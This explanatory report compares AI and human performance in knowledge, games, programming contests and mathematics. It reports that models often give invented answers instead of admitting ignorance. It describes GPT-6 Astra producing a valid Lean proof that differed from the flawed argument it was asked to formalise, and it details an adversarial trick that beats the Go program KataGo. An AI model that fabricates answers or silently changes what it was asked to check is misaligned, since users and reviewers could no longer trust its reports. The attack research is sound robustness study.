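| Most that a person could take in over 100 years (Zheng and Meister) | about 3 × 10^10 |
| Upper limit of the brain's synapses (Zheng and Meister) | 5 × 10^14 |
| Capacity of a model with 7 billion parameters (*Physics of Language Models*) | 1.4 × 10^10 |
| Capacity of a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, at the same rate | 3.2 × 10^12 |

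The largest model in the table could store about 3,000 times what Landauer estimated an adult remembers, but this compares the most a model could hold with what a person has actually retained. The brain's theoretical capacity is about 150 times the model's, although nobody knows how much of it the brain can use. Landauer's estimate also leaves out much of what people learn, such as how to ride a bicycle, which a list of facts would not capture.

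### Breadth and its limits

Breadth of knowledge is easier to compare, because people and models can answer the same questions. MMLU, a multiple-choice test that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020, covers 57 subjects, including law, medicine, physics and history. Crowdworkers without special training scored 34.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers estimated that experts would score about 90% in their own fields. Several models have since passed that mark, and the benchmark is now saturated. No single person is an expert in all 57 subjects, so a model at that level knows more across the whole range than any individual, even if specialists know more in their own fields. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) treats it as settled that models' factual knowledge is vastly broader than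 any person's.

Leading models can also answer questions and translate in dozens of languages, more than almost anyone has ever learned. They do worse in languages with less training text, and they are less accurate about less documented places, as the low scores on Ethiopian culture showed.

In the preprint *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026), a researcher at the company Pine AI, measured how far this knowledge extends into obscure subjects. The test has 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Some questions ask for a computer scientist's field and a real paper, system, employer or co-author. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably answer these questions about researchers with 10 to 50 citations, though the researchers' own colleagues could answer them easily. Everyone knows thousands of such facts about their family, town and workplace that no model has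 stored.

Li found that scores rose steadily with the logarithm of a model's size. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although they had improved greatly at reasoning. A model cannot work out the year a small museum opened the way it can work out the answer to a mathematics problem. The relation with size is probably less regular than Li's results suggest, because he dropped any question that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one missed.

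### False answers

A person who does not know when the museum opened will usually say so, but a model may invent a year. Li gives the example of a computer-security contest at his former university. In May 2024 GPT-4o had stored the fact that the contest existed, but made up the names of its challenges. By February 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet could list nineteen real challenges.

How often this happens depends on what the model knows and how willing it is to leave a question unanswered. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that the company had chosen to be difficult.

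| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A ranking by correct answers puts o4-mini ahead, although it gave nearly three times as many false ones. The paper argues that this scoring helps cause the problem. If a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and a blank both earn nothing, guessing can raise a score but never lower it. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, a guess with probability p of being right is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, which is positive only when p is above one half.

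AA-Omniscience, a 6,000-question test released in November 2025, uses this penalty. Only three of the models in its first results scored above zero, so the rest gave more wrong answers than right ones. Gemini 3 Pro, tested shortly afterwards, got 53% of the questions right, more than any earlier model. But it gave false answers to 88% of the remaining questions instead of declining to answer. These results are a year old, and newer models may do better. Neither test reports how people do from memory. People would probably answer far fewer questions correctly than the best models, since the questions cover so many fields, and would leave many more blank.

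### Copies that share their training

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that copying gives digital systems an advantage that brains cannot have. The connection strengths in a person's brain suit only that brain's neurons, so they would be useless in another person's head and are lost when the person dies. A digital model's connection strengths are numbers that work the same way on any suitable computer, so they can be copied.

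During training, developers can therefore run many copies at once, each on different text. Every copy calculates how its text should change the connection strengths, and all of them apply the average:

new w = w − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) / K

Here w stands for the strengths, g₁ to g_K for the changes that K copies calculated, and η for the size of the step. The copies remain identical, and each changes as if it had processed the text of all the others. People share what they learn mostly through language, and a sentence of twenty words carries about 100 bits at one bit per letter. Copies of a model with a trillion parameters can exchange a trillion numbers in one step. Many of those numbers are redundant, so comparing the two figures greatly overstates how much more knowledge the copies share, but an experienced surgeon has no comparable way to give a colleague her skill. Hinton also notes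 that this kind of sharing requires exact digital computation, which uses far more energy than a brain, which runs on about 20 watts.

This sharing happens during training. Once a model is in use, its connection strengths normally stay fixed, and information one copy receives from a customer does not reach the others unless the developer later trains on it or the surrounding software passes it on.

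Copies of a model also share its gaps and mistakes. A majority vote among copies helps only when they make different errors. Their answers vary somewhat, so a vote can correct an occasional slip, but it cannot supply a fact the model has not stored. Li found that models with the same parameters tend to give the same wrong answers about rare facts, so reliably that these answers can help identify related models.

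Running more copies costs money, too. Artificial Analysis puts the average cost of a task in its tests at $7.76 for Gemini 4 Carbon, so a thousand copies doing one task each would cost $7,760. Extra copies also cannot speed up work in which each step needs the result of the last. If a tenth of a job has to happen in sequence, a thousand copies that divide the rest perfectly will finish it less than ten times as fast as one copy.

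## Games and programming contests

A contest avoids most of the difficulties of building a human baseline. Both sides face the same task under the same rules, and the human competitors are often the best in the world, playing for prizes and reputation. A world champion clearly represents top human ability, which is harder to establish for a group of twelve hired accountants. However, contests rarely equalise resources. A machine may use far more computing power and electricity than a brain does, and its developers seldom publish how much.

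### Elo ratings

Chess players and chess programs both have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two numbers. If a win counts as one point and a draw as half, player A's expected score against player B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5, and a player with a 400-point lead has an expected score of about 0.91. After a game, each player's rating rises or falls in proportion to the difference between their actual and expected scores.

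The best chess engines have ratings near 3,700. Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human player, stood at 2,837 in spring 2025. With a gap of 863 points, the engine's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−863/400)) ≈ 0.993.

In 100 games, Carlsen could hope for one or two draws. By the same formula, he would have as large an advantage over a good club player rated 1,974 as his opponent has over him.

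The true gap is uncertain because engines earn their ratings almost entirely against other engines, and people against other people. The formula uses only rating differences, so adding 300 points to every engine's rating would not change the predictions for games between engines. If engine ratings are 300 points too high on the human scale, the engine's expected score falls only to 0.96.

### Search and self-play

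IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ in 1997, mainly by searching. It tried each legal move, each reply to that move, and so on for several turns. It then scored the positions it reached, using a formula its designers had built from thousands of features, such as the safety of the king. It worked backwards from those scores, assuming that each side would choose its best move, and played the move with the best guaranteed score.

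A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead for each side means examining 35^8, or about 2.25 trillion, positions. Deep Blue examined about 200 million a second, so this would have taken it more than three hours. With a shortcut called alpha-beta pruning, a program stops examining a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one it has already examined. In the best case, this reduces the number of positions to about 2 × 35^4, or three million, which Deep Blue could examine in 15 milliseconds.

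Go has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, and nobody had written a good formula for scoring its positions. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, learned to judge them instead. One neural network, trained on about 30 million positions from human games, suggested likely moves. Another, trained on games the program had played against itself, estimated who would win.

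AlphaZero, a successor that David Silver and colleagues described in 2018, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without any human games. It started with a single network whose connection strengths were random. For any position, the network gave a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. Before each move in a training game, the program explored possible continuations 800 times, each time following the moves with the largest value of

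Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Q is the average result a move has led to so far, P is the network's probability for it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries across all moves, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and N is 100. A move with Q = 0.55 and P = 0.2 that the search has tried 40 times scores 0.60. A move with Q = 0.50 and P = 0.3 that it has tried only 10 times scores 0.77, so the search explores the second move next, even though its results so far are slightly worse.

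After each game, the training algorithm adjusted the network to bring its probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual result. The improved network then made the next search better. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours on thousands of specialised chips. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many.

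In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then a leading conventional engine, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. Because most games were drawn, AlphaZero scored 574.5 out of 1,000, which corresponds to a lead of only about 52 Elo points. Stockfish added a small neural network of its own in 2020.

Poker and Stratego are harder to search because each player can see only part of the position. A player who always bets on strong cards and never on weak ones reveals which they hold, so a program has to randomise its bets. If a player bets the size of the pot, the opponent has to risk one unit to win two. When exactly one such bet in three is a bluff, calling and folding give the opponent the same result on average. Programs find these proportions by playing against themselves. Libratus beat four professionals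 at two-player poker over 120,000 hands in 2017, and Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019. At Stratego, a board game with concealed pieces, a program called Ataraxos beat the leading player Pim Niemeijer in 2025, with 15 wins, four draws and one loss.

### General models at chess

General models play chess far less well than engines. In August 2025 Kaggle, a data-science platform owned by Google, held a chess tournament in which eight of them played without access to an engine. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final. Carlsen, who was commentating, estimated o3's rating at about 1,200 and Grok 4's at about 800, roughly the level of casual players. In February 2026 Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led Kaggle's chess table. The table's ratings come from games between models, so they don't show how the models would do against people. Models released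 since then may play much better.

The transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, does not seem to be an obstacle to playing chess well. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer that could only play chess, using Stockfish's evaluations of positions from ten million games. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess without searching ahead. Lichess ratings tend to run higher than official ones, but the network was clearly very strong.

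The harness can also determine whether a system beats the best humans. A general model with a command line and permission to install software can run Stockfish and copy its moves. Together they would beat Carlsen, although the model itself might be no better at chess than before.

### A trick that beats a champion program

KataGo is a free Go program, trained largely by self-play, that plays far better than any professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first released in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. Their program trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

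An early version of the attack exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game. A later version won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. It let KataGo's stones form a ring around a small group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. More search lowered the attack's win rate, but it still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

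People can carry out the attack by hand. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, learned it and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help. He also used it to beat other leading programs.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions with such rings to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues tested that defence and two others. A newly trained attacker won 91% of games against the KataGo trained on ring positions. The researchers also spent nine rounds alternately training attackers and retraining KataGo, but a new attacker still won 81% of games. They then built a Go program on a different type of network, and an attacker won 78% of games against it. Some of the defences stopped the attacks the programs had trained on, but none stopped a new one. Later versions of KataGo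 may be more robust, but testing them against old attacks could not establish that.

This trick makes it harder to say whether KataGo is above human level. KataGo beats professionals, human amateurs easily beat the attacking program, and the attacking program beats KataGo. No set of Elo ratings can describe all three results, because each winner would need a higher rating than the player it beats, and the results form a circle. A single number therefore can't fully describe strength in Go, even though the game has clear rules.

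People might have exploitable habits too, but no human champion has ever faced an opponent that could practise millions of times against an exact, unchanging copy of him. Still, a professional who lost a large group this way would probably watch for it in the next game, while KataGo repeats the mistake until somebody retrains it. KataGo plays above human level against opponents who try to play good Go, but below it against an amateur who knows the trick. The second result matters more for a system that guards a computer network or detects fraud, because its opponents look for weaknesses on purpose.

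### Programming contests

General models do much better at competitive programming than at chess. AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, invites about a dozen of the world's best competitors to each division of its yearly World Tour Finals. In the algorithm division, competitors write programs that must compute exact answers to hard mathematical problems within a time limit. In the heuristic division, they work on a single problem for which finding the perfect answer is impractical, and try to get the best score they can.

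In July 2025 the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, won the ten-hour heuristic final, and an OpenAI model came second. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions* (2025) puts his margin at about 9.5%. OpenAI's models were not yet good enough to enter the algorithm division, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

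Before the next final, an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI came first in a four-hour AtCoder heuristic contest with 804 human entrants, according to the company. In July 2026, OpenAI's system won both divisions of the finals, although the organisers had chosen a heuristic problem meant to favour people. Psyho, quoted in Understanding AI, guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the system's score, but stressed how uncertain this was. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) explains that the final ranking used fresh inputs and only each competitor's last valid submission, so nobody could win by tuning a program to the inputs used for the provisional scores.

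In the algorithm division, the system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that no human solved problems C or E. The system solved C with little trouble but needed about three hours for D, which at least one finalist also solved. Even among five problems of the same kind, how hard a problem was for people was therefore a poor predictor of how hard it was for the system.

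This is strong evidence because the opponents were among the best in the world and the judging was automatic. However, OpenAI sponsored the event, and the match was an exhibition. According to a member of OpenAI's team, the system had no internet access and used a model comparable to GPT-5.6, with a small harness that let it use more computing on each problem. The amount of computing is unknown, so the result shows that the system was better than the finalists within the time limit, but not whether it was cheaper.

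Published summaries can lag behind such changes. Three months after the finals, *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng et al., 2026) still described agents as below the top human experts in AtCoder's heuristic contests.

AI had surpassed students in programming contests earlier. At the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three students share one computer for five hours. In the 2025 World Finals, the best team solved 11 of the 12 problems. OpenAI says its system solved all 12 within the same time limit, with an official ICPC judge marking its answers (The Decoder, *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, 2025). GPT-5 solved 11, and an experimental model solved the last on its ninth submission. Willison (2025) adds that the system could run its code but had no internet access.

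Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 problems in the ICPC, a programming contest for university teams, and Google DeepMind (2025) calculates that it would have come second among those teams. The ICPC adds up the times at which a team solves each problem, so Gemini's total time was 677 minutes, more than twice the length of the contest.

Results from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils, give a sense of how quickly AI systems are improving. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's system placed in the 49th percentile in 2024 and the 98th in 2025, when only five of 330 human contestants beat it.

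### Improving experts' code

EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions on 86 of 100 Scientific Coding* (1 December 2026) reported a test closer to useful work. For each task, a system started with a working scientific program and had up to 12 hours to improve or replace it, using development data. It won if its final program scored higher than an expert's solution on hidden test cases. Claude Opus 5.5 won on 86 of the 100 tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol on 81, GLM-5.3 on 67 and Grok 4.7 on 61. In 72 of its 86 wins, Opus beat the expert by more than five points.

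Each system attempted each task only once. If the 100 tasks were a random sample of similar ones, Opus's true success rate would plausibly lie between about 78% and 92%, and its five-task lead over Sol could be luck. It is also unclear how hard the experts had tried to maximise the score used in the test. A scientist may stop improving a program once it is good enough for her research, or prefer one that colleagues can understand. EconoTimes names neither the benchmark nor its makers, so readers cannot check these points, and the result deserves less weight than the AtCoder finals.

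The benchmark *FrontierCS 2* makes a similar comparison with a stricter definition of winning. Mang and colleagues took computer-science papers with published code, deleted the part that contained each paper's contribution, and gave agents five hours to write something better. To pass, an agent had to meet the target on every measure and every hidden workload. One task was based on a method for speeding up video generation, and the new code had to run in at most 96% of the original's time while keeping the picture quality nearly the same.

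Opus 5.5 passed 58% of the 48 tasks, and 16 of them were not passed by any agent. Most attempts that beat the original on a combined score still failed on at least one individual measure. The stricter rule may therefore explain part of the difference between 58% and 86%, although the tasks and time limits also differ.

Some of the successes contained real ideas. One task concerned a method for looking up a database entry without revealing which one. The original server sent back many values that the user rarely needed. Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced them with two checksums, a technique from disk storage, and shrank each reply far more than any other successful agent did. Mang and colleagues could not see this idea in the scores and noticed it only when they read the code.

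### Why contests do not settle everyday software work

A contest problem is complete and precise, and a program can judge the answer immediately. The competitor usually writes a short program from scratch and never has to maintain it. Professional programmers spend much of their time finding out what users want, changing large programs that other people wrote, and dealing with the consequences of earlier decisions.

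*Multi-step SWE* (2026) tests one of these differences by having agents keep building on their own code. Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of individual steps but completed only 18.5% of whole tasks. In the first fifth of a task, 54.7% of its attempts had passed every step up to that point, but by the last fifth only 19.2% had. Small failure rates add up over many steps. An agent that passed 90% of steps would finish only 35% of ten-step tasks if its failures were independent.

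Scientific programming also looks harder when the task involves more than raising a score. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), agents had an hour to repair or complete parts of scientific programs that ran to tens of thousands of lines. The best, Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded on 67.1% of 85 tasks. Terminal-Bench-Science uses workflows from scientists' own research. The best agent in its first results, the older Claude Opus 5, completed 30% of 70 tasks. The agents often failed, but the scores have no human baseline, so it is unclear whether scientists would do better in the same time.

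AI agents at OpenAI, whose system won at AtCoder, finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, according to company figures in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026). The figure was 25% for writing the software that runs OpenAI's models.

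## Mathematics and scientific problems

Since the start of 2025, AI systems have gone from failing hard exam questions to proving theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades without success. Exam results and new proofs need different kinds of evidence. Exam questions have known answers, so evaluators can compare a system's score with people's scores. For an unsolved problem, the only human result is that everyone who tried has failed. Comparing a system with that result means little unless we know who tried, for how long, and how many other problems the system attempted.

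### Questions with known answers

GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues published in 2023, is a multiple-choice test in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts answered 65% of the questions in their own fields correctly. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, the 198 questions that best separated experts from non-experts. Experts scored about 81% on these, but the researchers had used the same experts' answers to select the questions, which inflates the figure. When OpenAI tested a new group of experts in 2024, they scored about 70%. Google reported 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, which is 13 or 24 points above the experts, depending on the baseline, and the benchmark is now saturated. The model also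 answered questions in all three sciences, while each expert answered questions in only one.

Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in January 2025, has 2,500 questions on subjects from ancient inscriptions to hummingbird anatomy. The organisers tested every proposed question on several leading models and rejected those the models answered correctly, with a small allowance for lucky guesses. As with APEX-Accounting, this filter largely explains the low scores at launch, about 3% for GPT-4o and 9% for o1.

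The organisers published no human baseline. A specialist might answer the questions in her own field, but hardly anyone could answer many of the others, so o1 may have outscored nearly every individual with its 9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 44.4% shows how much models improved in a year, but not how far they are ahead of people. Some of the official answers are also doubtful. FutureHouse, a research non-profit, estimated in 2025 that 29% of the biology and chemistry answers conflicted with published evidence.

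At the International Mathematical Olympiad, pupils write full proofs for six problems worth seven points each. In 2025 the olympiad's coordinators gave Google's Gemini Deep Think an official score of 35 out of 42. OpenAI announced the same score for its model, but it was unofficial, based on marking by three former medallists. Even the official mark covered only the written proofs, because the organisers could not check how much computing a company had used or whether people had helped. Both systems solved five problems and failed the sixth. Their score was exactly the threshold for a gold medal, and five pupils had perfect scores. By the time of the 2026 olympiad, OpenAI had announced a solution to a well-known research problem, and a school contest could no longer show the limits of the best models.

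FrontierMath Tier 4 is much harder. Professional mathematicians wrote its problems to resemble research, but each has a definite answer that a program can check. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025 with 50 problems. In June 2026 Epoch issued a corrected set of 43, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the new set in September. It later solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Removing or repairing faulty problems cannot explain much of the rise from about 5%.

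Contamination is a more serious worry. Epoch AI's *Open Problems* (2026) discloses that OpenAI paid for the benchmark's creation, and the company had access to many of the answers. But Epoch withheld 20 of the original Tier 4 problems from OpenAI. If those 20 have stayed private, Astra must have solved nearly all of the ones still in the set without having seen them.

Epoch has published no human baseline for Tier 4. In 2025 it gave eight teams of mathematicians 23 problems from the wider FrontierMath collection, with four and a half hours and internet access. The average team solved 19%, and the teams together solved about 35%. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 22%. Teams with several weeks would surely have done better, so Astra's score is stronger evidence of speed and breadth than of an ability to solve problems that specialists cannot.

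### Problems nobody had solved

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester tracks on a website. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten of them. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that Bloom listed a problem as open if he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published, which was useful as a literature search but was not new mathematics.

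Genuine solutions followed in 2026, but companies mostly announced their successes. When OpenAI published ten results from Astra in August, eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* criticized the company for admitting to failures without disclosing their number or cost. The number matters because ten successes in 12 attempts would show much greater reliability than ten in 10,000.

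*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) records AI systems' failures as well as their successes on 68 open problems, which Bloom chose from 652 for their interest and difficulty. Each system gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and must produce a proof or disproof that a computer can check. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%) in the official run and reportedly five across all attempts. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI (2026). Every solution appeared after the tested models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised any of them.

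In the summer of 2026, Astra, a leading model working with a modest budget, scored only 3% on a fixed list of hard open problems. That does not put it below mathematicians, who had solved none of the problems when Bloom chose them.

In its largest release, on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each family answered one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of them. This figure is rough because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant. OpenAI estimated that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

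A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that one contained a sign error that ruined its central argument, and the other two relied on it. OpenAI revised 14 more. At the end of November, about 42% of the main results had computer-checked proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the rest to be correct or repairable, but he also expected some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

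The importance of the results also varies. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found seven relevant. A problem may be open because generations of mathematicians failed to solve it or because nobody tried, and only specialists can tell which. The release is strong evidence that a model can produce many new theorems, but no one yet knows how many of the 722 a capable mathematician could have proved in a month.

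### Two famous problems

Mathematicians had already tried to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. It asks whether, according to the equations that describe how fluids move, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, presents a proof that it can.

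The agents found the proof in 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. The group numbered about 10,000 at its largest. If that many had worked throughout, they would have put in about 880,000 hours, as much as 440 people working 2,000 hours each. The system did something that no person or group had managed, but few mathematical problems have ever received so much labour in so short a time.

The proof applies a smooth outside force to the fluid, which the Clay Institute's official wording allows. Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI* reports that the force caused controversy, because mathematicians mainly want to know whether the breakdown can happen without one. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published a 79-page paper claiming that it can. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* (2026)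 notes that a numerical calculation their proof needs had not yet been released. At the end of November, OpenAI had a computer-checked proof of the version with a force, and outsiders had not yet checked the stronger claim.

Alpöge announced a second proof the same day. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. It determines how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from its estimated value. Alpöge found the proof with Claude. By his account, he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood, while Claude supplied key steps near the end, some of which he had not yet mastered. This is evidence about what an expert and a model can do together, but it doesn't show what either could have done alone.

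Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had shown other mathematicians a 900-page draft of a rival proof, written without AI, months earlier. They are still examining it. If it is correct, people could prove the Riemann hypothesis without AI, although Claude and Alpöge finished first.

### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

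Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines long, far more than anyone could read. He wrote it in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. One part of Lean expands what the author wrote into elementary logical steps. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. This check is the same whoever wrote the proof, so readers do not have to trust the author or the AI system to have reasoned correctly.

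They still have to trust a few other things. A day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

- The statement is right. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had examined it.
- The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people had run it and obtained the same result.
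- The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version.
- The proof does not exploit a fault in Lean. Several kernels, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

The first point matters because Lean checks only the statement it is given, and a small mistake in translation can turn a hard problem into an easy one. For example, if 2 and 3 are natural numbers in Lean, then 2 − 3 is 0, so a formula copied carelessly from a textbook can change meaning.

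Even when the formal statement is right, a Lean proof does not guarantee that an accompanying paper is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof of the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof used the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. They asked Astra to write the same argument in Lean. It returned a valid proof using the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the check succeeded although the submitted argument was wrong.

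Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes. The paper's stated bound on one quantity uses four extra derivatives (rates of change) of another function, but the bound proved in the Lean code uses five, so it is weaker. The researchers do not say that the paper is wrong, and Hansen believes that the code solves the problem, but they argue that referees still have to check the paper. OpenAI says its models may have produced two separate proofs.

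A correct proof can also leave mathematicians with little understanding. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the basis of particle physics, is mathematically sound, which is half of another Clay problem. It kept the 1,147-page written version private. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists accepted the result on 10 November after checking that the Lean statement matched the problem. They said they did not claim to fully understand the written proof. The Lean check is enough to establish that the system proved something new. But mathematicians usually also want a proof to explain why a theorem is true, and so far they have much less evidence that AI systems do this better than people.

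The Clay Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Its own rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

Translating known proofs into Lean allows a more direct comparison with people. Buzzard has led a project to do this for Fermat's Last Theorem since 2024, on a five-year grant. Anthropic reports that a team of Claude agents finished the translation in 11 days in August 2026, with people writing only the one-line statement of the goal. The agents built on the work of Buzzard's project, which makes them look faster than they were, but the difference in speed is still very large.

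### Tasks beyond any unaided person

Some scientific problems require too much calculation for people to do by hand. The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson tried with the weather during the First World War. He spent about six weeks calculating how conditions over part of Europe had changed during six hours in 1910. He calculated that air pressure had risen by 145 hectopascals, when it had hardly changed. Weather forecasters have used computers since the 1950s, so it would be misleading to credit AI with overtaking people here. It is fairer to compare AI with the computer models that forecasters already had.

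Conventional weather models divide the atmosphere into a grid and apply the laws of physics to each cell in small time steps. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind described in 2023, instead learned from about four decades of past weather. It uses the current weather and the weather six hours ago to predict the weather six hours ahead, then feeds that prediction back in to forecast further. It was more accurate than the main model of the European weather centre, ECMWF, on 90% of 1,380 measures, and it produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip. However, its training data and starting conditions came from systems that use conventional physics. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that ECMWF's physics model still did better than leading AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind, which are rare or absent in the training data.

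A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Laboratories can spend months or years determining that shape with X-rays or electron microscopes. The CASP contest tests prediction programs fairly by using proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the backbone of a typical protein with an error of about 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom. The next best method had an error of 2.8 ångströms.

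AlphaFold was clearly better than earlier programs, but Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues reported in 2023 that even its most confident predictions had about twice the error of good experimental structures, and that about a tenth of those predictions had substantial mistakes. It is far faster and cheaper than an experiment and has given biologists predicted shapes for some 200 million proteins, but they still need to measure the details that matter.

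### Who found it, and who chose the question

A discovery can be real even when it is unclear who deserves credit for it. Suppose a company announces that its model helped to make a scientific discovery, and a laboratory replies that it had worked on the question for years and had shared its findings with the model. If so, the model contributed only what it added to those findings. Reading an unpublished idea and developing it is a valuable ability, but a different one from coming up with the idea. Outsiders would need the full record of what the model received and produced to judge how much it added.

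A dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof raised a similar question. Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, using Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their drafts and did not get an answer. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Searching published papers would not detect this kind of contamination.

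OpenAI says it started this work after hearing a rumour that two of the Clay problems had been solved. It set its agents to work on all the remaining ones, then moved most of the agents to Navier–Stokes after they solved a related problem. Its staff also passed useful findings between groups of agents. The agents found the proof, but people directed the search and had a hint that earlier mathematicians lacked.

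Nobody outside OpenAI knows who chose the questions behind the 722 manuscripts. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* they doubted anyone at the company had thought of some of the questions, which were very specialised or contrary to what experts believed. They suspected the model had posed these itself. OpenAI did not reply to the magazine on this point. If the mathematicians are right, the model may have some skill at choosing research directions. It may also have chosen questions that suited its methods, in which case the results are weaker evidence of how well it would do on a problem a mathematician gave it.

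## Medicine, office work and forecasting

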